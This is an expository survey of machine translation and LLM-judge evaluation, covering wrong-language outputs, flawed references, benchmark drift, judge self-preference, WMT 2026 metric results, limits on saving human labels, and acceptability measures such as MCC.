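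The metrics do penalise untranslated text. In an experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, CometKiwi-XL gave human reference translations an average score of 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source 0.23. When they replaced the first half of each reference with source text, the average fell to 0.38, close to the 0.41 for references with that half deleted. A good Russian translation of an English dialogue is harder to catch, because it keeps the meaning and reads well.

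Choosing by consensus doesn't solve the problem either. Kanojia and colleagues tried an MBR-like selector, which reduced flagged documents from 154 to 87. If several candidates are in Russian, their similarity to each other raises their scores.

Their solution was to subtract a penalty whenever the identifier finds the wrong language:

final score = standardised metric score − 3 × identifier's confidence

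In the Kazakh example, the penalty lowered the Russian candidate's score from 0.82 to −2.18, so the Kazakh candidate won with 0.71. Across all the documents, the penalty removed every flagged selection, but it made the average MetricX score 0.05 points worse.

The penalty depends on the language identifier, so it also applies to correct Indonesian translations that the identifier mislabels as Malay. An identifier with a single label for Arabic would not detect a translation into the wrong variety of Arabic. The penalty also addresses only one known failure, and the improved selector still chose many translations that people rated far below those of leading systems.

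### References that are worse than the output

A metric that uses a reference can easily detect when a system has translated into Russian instead of Kazakh, because the output looks nothing like the reference. But the metric also uses the reference as the standard for a good translation, and strong systems now often translate better than the people who write the references.

At WMT in 2025, human references were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In English to Chinese, ten systems scored above the human translation. In English to Russian, the human translation scored 70.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4. If a system improves on a clumsy phrase in the reference, a word-overlap metric scores it lower than a system that repeats the phrase. Kocmi and colleagues add that the annotators' taste may explain some of these results, and that the references aren't checked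 repeatedly, as a published or legal translation would be.

Metrics can mistake a good reference for a bad one. The organisers had GPT-4.1 and Command A score the references in 13 language pairs. The Russian reference received the lowest average, 69.7, which agrees with the human judgements. The Icelandic reference had the second lowest, 72.9, but people rated it almost ten points above the best system, so discarding references with low metric scores would have removed one of the best. Command A scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, probably because Command A's developers had not optimised the model for Icelandic.

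Machine-made references create a different problem, because a system that helped write them can get a high score for resembling its own output. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to score 38 systems against references they had built. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of those references, came first with 64.0 but was eighth in the human ranking.

GPT-5.5 wrote the references for 23% of the documents, which probably explains at least part of this. It could also have benefited on the other 77% if the models that wrote those references have a similar style. A simple test would be to compare its rank on the two sets of documents.

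The same references worked well for the ranking as a whole. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference over 30 systems. The chrF ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking when it used the machine-made references and 0.82 when it used the human ones. Even with a tau that high, a metric can rank one system seven places too high.

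The references were produced with several precautions against circularity. No system wrote more than a quarter of them, and each has a record of its origin, so testers can exclude those written by a competing system. These precautions deal with direct copying, but not with a style that machine-written texts share. The metrics used to select the references are also related to some of the metrics that will use them, so the same mistake could affect both selection and scoring.

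The 2025 automatic ranking combined metrics that use references with metrics that don't, so that each kind could compensate for the other's weaknesses. This gives reasonable protection when only one kind fails. But in Egyptian Arabic, even the trained metrics that used a reference both ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1.

### Benchmarks that systems outgrow

A benchmark can become less accurate as systems improve, even if nobody changes it. Suppose an automatic scorer catches every bad output but also wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. For a system that gets half of its outputs right, about 5% of the recorded failures are scorer mistakes. For a system that gets 98% right, the scorer records 6.9 failures per 100 outputs, and 4.9 of them, or 71%, are wrong.

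When two strong systems are close in quality, small differences in how the scorer treats them can reverse their order. For example, one system might get 98% of its outputs right and a rival 96%. If the scorer fails every wrong output, but also wrongly fails 5% of the first system's good outputs and 2% of the rival's, the first system scores 93.1% and the rival scores 94.1%.

*GenEval*, a 2023 benchmark for image generators, uses an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture, to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for in the right number, colour and position. Its results agreed well with human judgements when it was released. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that, for current image generators, the original benchmark's scores could differ from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points. The paper calls this benchmark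 drift and concludes that the best models had probably reached the limit of what the original test could measure some time earlier.

An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for making images follow their prompts more closely, found much the same thing. The original scorer had failed 227 of the method's images. GPT-5.5 re-checked these and judged that 190 (84%) did satisfy the prompt. This is weaker evidence than a human check, and the audit covered only the failures, so it can't show how many bad images the scorer had passed. But if GPT-5.5 is even roughly right, scorer errors account for most of the method's shortfall from a perfect score.

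Kamath and colleagues replaced the prompts with harder ones and the detector with Soft-TIFA, a method that uses a model to answer questions about each element of the picture separately and then combines the answers. They expect it to drift more slowly than a single overall score, but don't rule out drift. The model that answers the questions may in turn fall behind the image generators.

Researchers have tried two other repairs. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores images on another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, with two different vision-language models and reports the results separately. If the two disagree about which image generator is better, the reader knows that the result depends on the scorer, but they may share an error even when they agree. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps generating new prompts so that developers can't tune a system to a fixed list, though its creators acknowledge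 that its results still depend on the scoring model.

For the 2025 WMT translation report, subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", Kocmi and colleagues kept the news, speech and social media texts that looked hardest, because a text that most systems translate almost perfectly does little to separate them. They found these texts with a newer version of the source-only blind scorer from an earlier section, which is useless as a metric but can predict which texts will be hard to translate. Then, for the human evaluation, they kept the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most.

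There were too few stories to filter the literary texts this way, and those texts got the highest scores. In English to Estonian, the best system averaged 96.8 on literature, 83.0 on news and 71.0 on speech. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the speech texts also contained transcription errors and the literary texts came from a single story.

Harder texts make it easier to tell strong systems apart, but they are also harder for the human translators who write the references. The predictor may need replacing too, because it learned from human scores of earlier systems and may miss what is difficult for newer ones.

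### Judges that favour their own answers

An LLM judge may give higher scores to text from its own model. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a win rate cannot separate it from better quality. If a judge chooses its own answers 70% of the time, and reliable human judges choose them just as often, it has shown no bias.

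*Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answers − gold score for those answers

This accounts for quality only as well as the gold judgements do. Gold judgements are hard to get for strong systems, for the reasons in the earlier sections, and they may be biased themselves if they come from another model.

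*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses questions where the judge's own answer is known to be wrong. Voting for a wrong answer looks like favouritism, but a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a mistake in someone else's solution. The study therefore checks how often the judge votes for wrong answers from another model of similar ability:

self-preference = votes for its own wrong answers − votes for the other model's wrong answers

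If a judge voted for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for the other model's 55% of the time, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference. The method only works on questions with a definite answer, which rules out most translation and writing. The result also depends on the other model, because the comparison could hide a real preference if both models make the same mistakes in the same style.

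Self-preference can disappear when researchers control for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten LLM judges scored material that they and other models had selected. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and those for other models', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good material from bad, no positive self-preference remained. The judges were slightly harsher on the originality of their own selections.

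An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average. However, the judges differed widely, so some may favour themselves while others do the opposite. Anyone relying on a single judge would need to test it. Labelling the material as the judge's own or another model's did bias the scores, so it makes sense to hide who produced each output.

In the 2025 translation scores for English to Czech, GPT-4.1 rated Gemini 2.5 Pro above itself, with averages of 91.5 and 89.7, while Command A put GPT-4.1 slightly ahead of Gemini. People preferred Gemini by almost eight points. GPT-4.1 may still have scored its own translations too generously, but any such self-preference was too small to put them ahead of Gemini's.

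The usual precaution is to stop models from judging their own outputs, or to average the scores of a panel of judges from different companies. Models that don't judge their own outputs can still favour other models from the same family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference. It cites earlier work that still found it after adjusting for quality, and another study in which judges favoured models that behave like them, whoever had built them. A panel from several companies can therefore still share a preference if its models write and reason alike.

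## How well do language models rank strong systems as judges?

Biases in LLM judges matter most when they change how systems rank. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues found that LLM judges did well at ranking systems, while reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual translations. A year later, the best LLM judges did best at both tasks.

### The 2026 translation results

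The table gives results from WMT's 2026 findings report, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. *Hy-MT3* adds a row for Tencent's own judge, TransRubric. The figures are averaged over eight translation directions. PDP is the correlation between human and metric score differences on individual segments, and SPA is soft pairwise accuracy over systems.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
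|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, with Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The top three judges are too close to separate without confidence intervals. TransRubric and the plain Gemini entry use the same model, so Tencent's detailed rubric made little difference here. The judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did worse than chrF at both levels. But a small model isn't necessarily a bad judge. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and these correlated better with human judgements at the system level than trained neural metrics did.

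The judges' progress on individual translations is hard to measure. At the segment level, GPT-4.1 scored below chrF in 2025, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored well above it in 2026. Newer models probably explain part of the change, but WMT also switched to PDP from tie-calibrated accuracy, which favours finely graded scores like chrF's.

### Why text overlap stays close

At the system level, chrF is only 0.034 behind Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it just counts shared runs of characters. (The gap looks larger in terms of what SPA measures. The average distance between human and metric p-values is 0.110 for chrF and 0.076 for Gemini, so chrF's is about 45% larger.)

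Averaging over many segments reduces a noisy metric's disadvantage. Suppose two metrics are unbiased, but one has twice the random error of the other on each segment. The table shows how often each would identify the better of two systems. The lead is the true difference between the systems, in units of the more precise metric's error on one segment.

| True lead | Precise metric, 1 segment | Noisy metric, 1 segment | Precise metric, 400 segments | Noisy metric, 400 segments |
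|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 54% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 51% | 84% | 69% |

When the lead is clear, 400 segments are enough for either metric to identify the better system, but the precise metric is much more reliable when the lead is narrow. A competition with many clear differences between systems can therefore make chrF look nearly as good as an LLM judge, even if chrF is considerably worse at ordering the top systems.

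WMT's 2026 test probably contained many clear differences between systems. WMT (2026) asked participants to prioritise eight translation directions, including English to Northern Sámi, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic. In the 2025 results for Egyptian Arabic, some systems' human scores were more than 70 points apart.

chrF also had information that the LLM judges in the table did not, because it compared each translation with a reference. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22 suggest how much this can be worth. They start from the same language model, but COMET-22, which uses a reference, has an SPA of 0.862 and COMETKiwi-22 has 0.724. The 2026 references may have suited chrF especially well, since they were themselves based on machine translations. Good systems often word things similarly, so their output may share many character runs with such references.

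### Two LLM judges and the top four models

Averages over all systems don't show how well a judge orders the best ones. *Hy-MT3* includes results that allow a comparison of two LLM judges, although Tencent doesn't present them that way. Both judges scored the same models on four translation benchmarks. One was TransRubric, which here averaged verdicts from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The other was a GEMBA prompt run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

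Tencent tested 14 models in thinking mode, in which they reason before translating. The two judges ordered 83 of the 91 pairs of models the same way, for a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Six of the eight disagreements were among the four models that both judges ranked highest.

| Model | TransRubric score | TransRubric place | GEMBA score | GEMBA place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 1 | 82.68 | 4 |
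| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 2 | 82.77 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 3 | 82.96 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 4 | 83.25 | 1 |

The judges ranked the top four models in exactly opposite orders. These translations have no human scores, so nobody knows which judge was closer to human judgement. The GEMBA scores differ by less than 0.6 points, and with only four models, an exact reversal could happen by chance. The judge that uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ranked that model first, which may be self-preference.

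The two judges agreed more closely on the benchmark built from WMT's 2026 texts. The same five thinking models led under both, with only two swaps between neighbours. So the reversal isn't a general rule about LLM judges, but it shows that two judges can have a tau of 0.82 over 14 models and still disagree completely about which of the top four is best.

### Choosing between two translations

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on individual pairs of recent translations. They took 300 English texts from WMT's 2024 and 2025 competitions, each with two Russian translations, and had three professional linguists mark the errors. They used the annotations from two of the linguists as the standard. The table shows how often other annotators and judges picked the translation with the better error score.

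| Annotator or judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Third professional linguist | 75.3% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 69.3% |
| Bilingual non-translators, seeing both translations | 68.0% |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.4 alone | 67.0% |
| Bilingual non-translators, seeing one translation at a time | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with five other prompts | 53.7–60.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 58.3% |

The prompt for ORBIT, the researchers' own judge, includes example translations with errors marked by experts. With the same underlying model, this prompt was at least seven points more accurate than any of the five others, so the choice of prompt mattered far more here than in Tencent's comparison. Part of the advantage may come from learning what this team counts as an error, since linguists wrote the examples under the same annotation scheme. The researchers also chose translations of varied quality, and accuracy would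 probably be lower when both translations in a pair are very good.

The non-translators did slightly better when they could see both translations. Similarly, *PEAR* reports that a metric trained to compare two translations beat one trained to score them separately, when both used the same data and starting model.

### Ranking models by correct answers

For questions with known answers, researchers can check a judge's ranking without human ratings. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, did this with five benchmarks, ranking 10 to 27 models on each. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so models had to answer in their own words. A judge then saw two models' answers, but not the reference answer, and chose whichever of the two it was more confident was right.

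To turn these choices into a ranking, Remeli and Hardt used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength θ, chosen to fit the results as well as possible. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. As a baseline, they asked each judge to mark answers individually as correct or incorrect. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was the hardest benchmark for the judges.

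| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau on SimpleQA: comparing answers | Tau on SimpleQA: marking answers | Mean tau, five benchmarks: comparing | Mean tau, five benchmarks: marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
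| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Strong judges did about equally well whether they marked answers individually or compared them in pairs. Three of the four weak judges did better on SimpleQA when comparing answers. One likely reason is that a judge that is too lenient or too harsh with every answer still has to pick one of the two. Phi-4's marks were misleading because it penalised cautious models by usually counting "I don't know" as incorrect, while the benchmark's accuracy figure ignored such answers. Gemma, the exception among the weak judges, accepted 91% of the attempted answers, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models, so its marks ranked the models fairly well.

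These results don't show that the judges can order the best models. The models varied widely in ability. Those on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, ranged at least from GPT-4o down to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they restored these models for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the number of models rose from 27 to 41 and tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But tau covers all 820 pairs of the 41 models, so a ranking that swapped 20 separate pairs of neighbours, including first and second place, would still have a tau of 0.95.

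The accuracy ranking also measures something different from human preference. When two answers are both correct, people may prefer the one with the clearer explanation, but both count equally towards accuracy.

### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these comparisons, the judge still tended to choose the answer from the more accurate model, and average tau with the accuracy ranking fell only from 0.80 to 0.68.

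One of the cues was echo, where some models continue past their final answer by repeating the last sentence or by inventing another question and answering it. On BIG-Bench Hard, an automatic check found echo in 65% of answers, with rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for the smallest Qwen model. Less accurate models echoed more, so a judge that penalises repetition will often favour the more accurate model.

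To test whether echo caused the preference, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers in which neither answer echoed and both were right or both were wrong. They appended three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair and asked o3 to choose between the two.

| Version of the pair | How often o3 chose answer A |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

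The effect was much smaller when exactly one answer was correct. In 108 such pairs, the difference between adding echo to A and adding it to B was 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero, compared with the 52 points reported above. The judge apparently relied on tidiness mainly when correctness didn't distinguish the two answers.

Echo is a good cue for telling a weak model from a strong one, but it can't separate two strong models that both stop when they should. It would also be easy to manipulate, because a developer could train a model to stop on time and win more comparisons without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test how their rankings hold up against models tuned to win.

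Adjusting the rankings for answer length, formatting and self-preference changed little, but such adjustments remove only the cues that researchers have thought to measure.

### When a better model looks worse

A judge that gets some answers wrong can reverse the ranking of models that are more accurate than it is. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100, model A is right on the same 80 plus five more, and model B is right on the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge would then mark 95 of A's answers correct and only 85 of B's, because it also marks an answer correct when it and the model make the same mistake.

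| | Correct answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

A model loses a point each time it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong. Real models also make mistakes that the judge doesn't, so a complete reversal of the ranking is unlikely. But Dorner and colleagues found that the order changed considerably when they used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark the ten best models of mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Llama scored 79%.

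They make a similar point about chat models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with expert preferences about 85% of the time, yet LLM judges did not consistently preserve the human order of the best models. In general, if a judge agrees with the true verdict on a share a of a model's outputs, its estimate of the model's score can be wrong by up to 1 − a in either direction. Without further assumptions, it can only be trusted to order two models whose true scores differ by more than

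2 × (1 − a)

At 85% agreement, a judge's estimate of the gap between two models can be off by up to 30 percentage points. Agreement would have to exceed 99% for both models to guarantee the correct order when they are two points apart.

This is a worst case, in which the judge overrates one model and underrates the other as much as possible. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to which model it is judging, a much less accurate judge can still rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct label only 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and the MMLU ranking stayed almost intact. So the agreement rate alone is a poor guide to whether a judge will rank strong models correctly.

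### How many human labels can a judge save?

One way to correct a judge's bias is to have people label some of the outputs, as in the prediction-powered method from an earlier section. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs the judge scores.

Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are truly good and a the share of outputs on which the judge's pass or fail agrees with the truth. The theorem assumes that

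0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

It also assumes that people label a random sample of outputs as either good or bad, and that the correction must give an unbiased estimate for any model. The correction may use the judge's verdicts but not the content of the questions.

The proof starts from the fraction of labels saved. With unlimited judge verdicts, this fraction is ρ², the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no other method meeting these conditions can save more. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half, first with a long proof that checks every case and then with a shorter argument that goes roughly as follows.

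1. Replace each verdict with c, the probability that an output with that verdict is really good. If 95% of the outputs that the judge passes are good, a pass becomes 0.95. This can't lower ρ².
2. Treat c as a prediction of the truth, which is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. The squared error is (1 − c)² with probability c and c² with probability 1 − c, which averages c(1 − c).
3. Define the judge's soft error rate, e, as the average of 2c(1 − c). This is how often the judge would be wrong if it passed each output with probability c. The average squared error is then e/2.
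4. The truth has variance b(1 − b), so ρ² = 1 − e / (2b(1 − b)).
5. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, e is at least 1 − b, the model's own error rate. Putting this into the formula gives

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

The last line also shows that the limit is stricter for weaker models. If a model is right 75% of the time and the judge is no more accurate than the model, the judge can save at most a third of the labels.

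Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and the judge marks all ten wrong outputs, plus ten right ones, as wrong. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, and ρ² is 0.44, the limit for b = 0.9. A judge that marked all 100 outputs as right would also agree 90% of the time but would save nothing.

In experiments with models from 2024, the savings were usually less than half. On MMLU, they exceeded half only when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail increased the savings, but they were still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

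### The same calculation for human preferences

The theorem fits questions with right answers better than comparisons between chatbots or translations. In a comparison, b is the share of contests that a model wins. A model might win 60% of the time while the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. Then a, the judge's agreement rate, is larger than b, which breaks the theorem's assumption even if the judge is the weaker model.

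There is still a limit, because the saving depends on ρ² in any case. If a model wins half its contests and the judge errs equally often in both directions, then

fraction of labels saved = (2a − 1)²

| Agreement with a human verdict | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 64% |

The 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a 49% reduction in the labels needed. This fits the experiments of Dorner and colleagues, in which using GPT-4 sometimes reduced the labels needed by almost half, but never by a full half.

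Agreement that high is unlikely when two strong systems produce similar outputs. If 70% of people prefer the same output in each pair, a judge can agree with an individual at most 70% of the time and replace at most 16% of the human labels. A judge therefore replaces the smallest share of human labels on close comparisons, which also need the most labels.

The saving in human labels for the difference between two systems' scores is also a squared correlation. Gao and colleagues propose rating metrics by their average saving over all pairs of systems. Because the correlation is squared, a metric can save labels even if it consistently prefers the worse translation. The human labels show the direction of the error, and the correction reverses it.

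The share of labels a judge saves when comparing two systems depends only on the correlation within that pair. PDP pools all the system pairs, so large differences between strong and weak systems can raise it. Squaring Gemini 3.6 Flash's PDP of 0.736 therefore doesn't show that the model saves 54% of the labels.

### Stronger judges and checkable tasks

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more than half the labels. If its error rate is a fraction f of the model's, the theorem's limit rises to

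largest possible saving = 1 − f/2

A judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 75%, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it by up to 95%. A company could therefore use an expensive model to evaluate cheaper ones with relatively few human labels. It can't do this for the best model available unless judging an answer is easier than producing it.

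On some tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. A program can test generated code, and a judge that has the correct answer to a mathematics problem can mark solutions it couldn't have found. Dorner and colleagues add that researchers may have enough data to train a specialised judge for some tasks. In translation, noticing a missing paragraph is easier than translating the whole document well, but deciding which of two complete and fluent translations better conveys the author's tone may be no easier than translating.

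A judge that is weaker than a model overall can still be stronger in some subjects, where the savings might be larger. Dorner and colleagues checked this by dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the saving varied widely between subjects but never reached half. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the saving exceeded half in six subjects.

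## Why can a metric that ranks well fail to judge acceptability?

Even a metric that put every pair of systems in the right order would not show whether any of them was good enough to use. Take a metric that scores outputs from 0 to 1 and replace each score m with

new score = 0.9 + 0.1m

The outputs stay in the same order, but now they all score at least 0.9.

| Output | Original score | New score |
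|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.920 |

A company that publishes anything scoring 0.9 or more would publish only A under the original scores and all three under the new ones.

The change would not affect any of the agreement measures in the earlier sections. Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau use only the order of the scores. Pearson's correlation stays the same because the factor of 0.1 cancels out of its formula. Soft pairwise accuracy also stays the same, because shrinking every difference by the same factor does not change the p-values. Tie calibration would only make the margin a tenth as wide.

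A scorer can also judge acceptability perfectly and rank badly. If it gives 1 to every usable output and 0 to every unusable one, any two usable outputs get the same score, even when one is better.

Moving the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.99 would fix the rescaling problem, but no cut-off can fix scores that aren't comparable across source texts. WMT's segment-level measures can miss this second problem because they compare only translations of the same source. Suppose a usable translation of an easy text scores 0.9 and an unusable one scores 0.7, while usable and unusable translations of a hard text score 0.6 and 0.4. The metric ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off low enough to accept the usable translation at 0.6 also accepts the unusable one at 0.7.

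### The best of a bad set

The highest-scoring output may still be poor, because all the alternatives may be worse. Kanojia and colleagues concluded that none of their candidate translations was trustworthy for some documents in Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian. In WMT's 2025 results for Egyptian Arabic, even the best system averaged 77, below the 85 that the 2026 guidelines set for a translation needing little or no proofreading.

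An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose system X produces 98 translations that score 95 and two that score 0, while all 100 of system Y's translations score 92. X has the higher average, 93.1, but a company that publishes translations without checking them might prefer Y. *Hy-MT3* points out that in game translation, a single damaged formatting tag can break the game.

Common errors can be hard to see in an average too. Tencent analysed 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them and missing or added content in 21%. On a standard 33-language benchmark, Tencent's LLM judge gave the same model averages of 88 to 92 out of 100. The benchmark texts are different and probably easier, so the figures don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only the benchmark scores would be unlikely to guess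 that accuracy problems were so common in real-world translations.

### Precision, recall and the Matthews coefficient

To test whether a metric can judge acceptability, researchers need people to label each output as acceptable or not. They then choose a cut-off score, count every output above it as acceptable, and compare the results with the human labels. Here are invented results for 100 translations, 20 of which are good enough to publish.

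| | Good enough | Not good enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Scorer rejects | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of good outputs that the scorer accepts, also 12 out of 20. If a company published everything this scorer accepted, 40% of it would be faulty. Low recall is less dangerous, but it means paying people to check translations that need no changes.

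The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table. With TP and FP for the good and bad outputs that the scorer accepts, and FN and TN for the good and bad ones that it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the example, MCC is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5. MCC is Pearson's correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. It is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to quality.

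| Scorer | Correct verdicts | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer above | 84% | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Rejects everything | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0 |

A scorer that rejects everything without reading it gets 80% of the verdicts right, only four points less than the real one. (For both blind scorers, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers count as 0.) The F-score, a common average of precision and recall, has the opposite weakness when most outputs are good. It is

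F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 77% of the outputs are good, accepting all of them gives an F-score of 87%, while MCC is still 0.

Such a high share of good outputs is realistic. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) found that professional annotators had marked no errors in between 18.9% and 77% of WMT translations from 2022 to 2024, depending on the test set.

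This range has a large effect on precision. The scorer in the example accepts 60% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If those rates stayed the same, its precision would be 58% on the test set with the fewest error-free translations and 95% on the one with the most. Precision measured on strong systems therefore overstates precision on weaker ones, even if the scorer accepts the same shares of good and bad translations from both.

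Some metrics can hardly separate acceptable from unacceptable output at any cut-off. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of automatic correction for low-resource languages, tested *COMETKiwi-22*, the reference-free metric from the opening section, on 716 segments. The metric gave almost the same average scores to translations that needed editing and to those that didn't. A classifier that the study used to decide whether a translation needed editing had a precision of 44%, which rose to only 53% with a much stricter cut-off.

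### WMT's error-free task

WMT26 (2026) introduced an error-free task, in which a scorer has to predict which translations meet the standard from the opening section: a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. Errors include problems of style, register or local convention, and failures to follow the translator's instructions. A translation that scores 95 but has one small marked error fails, although many readers would happily use it.

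Scorers aren't allowed to use a reference translation, because a company publishing new translations wouldn't have one. Unless a team opts out, the organisers also turn its entries from the score-prediction task into yes-or-no verdicts, so the same scorer can be evaluated on both ranking and acceptability. They chose MCC as the main measure because they expected one label to be much more common than the other, and they included a baseline scorer that rejects everything.

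The human evaluation samples weaker systems less often as it proceeds. This saves effort, but it probably raises the share of error-free translations in the test, which in turn raises every scorer's precision. A company using one of the weaker systems should expect lower precision.

A fixed human cut-off also makes the labels depend on how harsh the annotator is. If the same harsh person scores every system, the ranking hardly changes, but fewer translations reach 85. Suppose annotators' scores for one translation are normally distributed around 88 with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the average spread among the ten annotators in *Hy-MT3*. About 42% of annotators would then score it below 85 and fail it. WMT's written descriptions of the scale may make its annotators more consistent than this, but translations close to 85 will still be the hardest to label reliably.

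In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry built with these uncertainties in mind. Their scorer asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score but not a list of errors. They chose among prompts using a ROC curve, which shows the shares of good and bad translations accepted at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good translation outscores a randomly chosen bad one.

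Unlike WMT's segment-level ranking measures, the area under the curve compares translations of different texts, so it can show when no single cut-off would work for a metric. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so changing each score m to 0.9 + 0.1m would not affect it. It also doesn't determine where the cut-off should go.

Garland and Berger illustrate this with two scorers that have similar ROC curves. One reaches a slightly higher MCC at its best cut-off, but its MCC falls quickly on either side. The other has a lower, broader peak. They looked for the broad kind because they had to set their cut-offs using human scores from earlier competitions. Annotators in those competitions saw one translation at a time, but in 2026 they saw three side by side, which could move scores up or down. Garland and Berger couldn't measure this change because they wrote before the 2026 human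 scores came out, so they accepted a slightly lower peak in exchange for an MCC that would fall less if the best cut-off moved.

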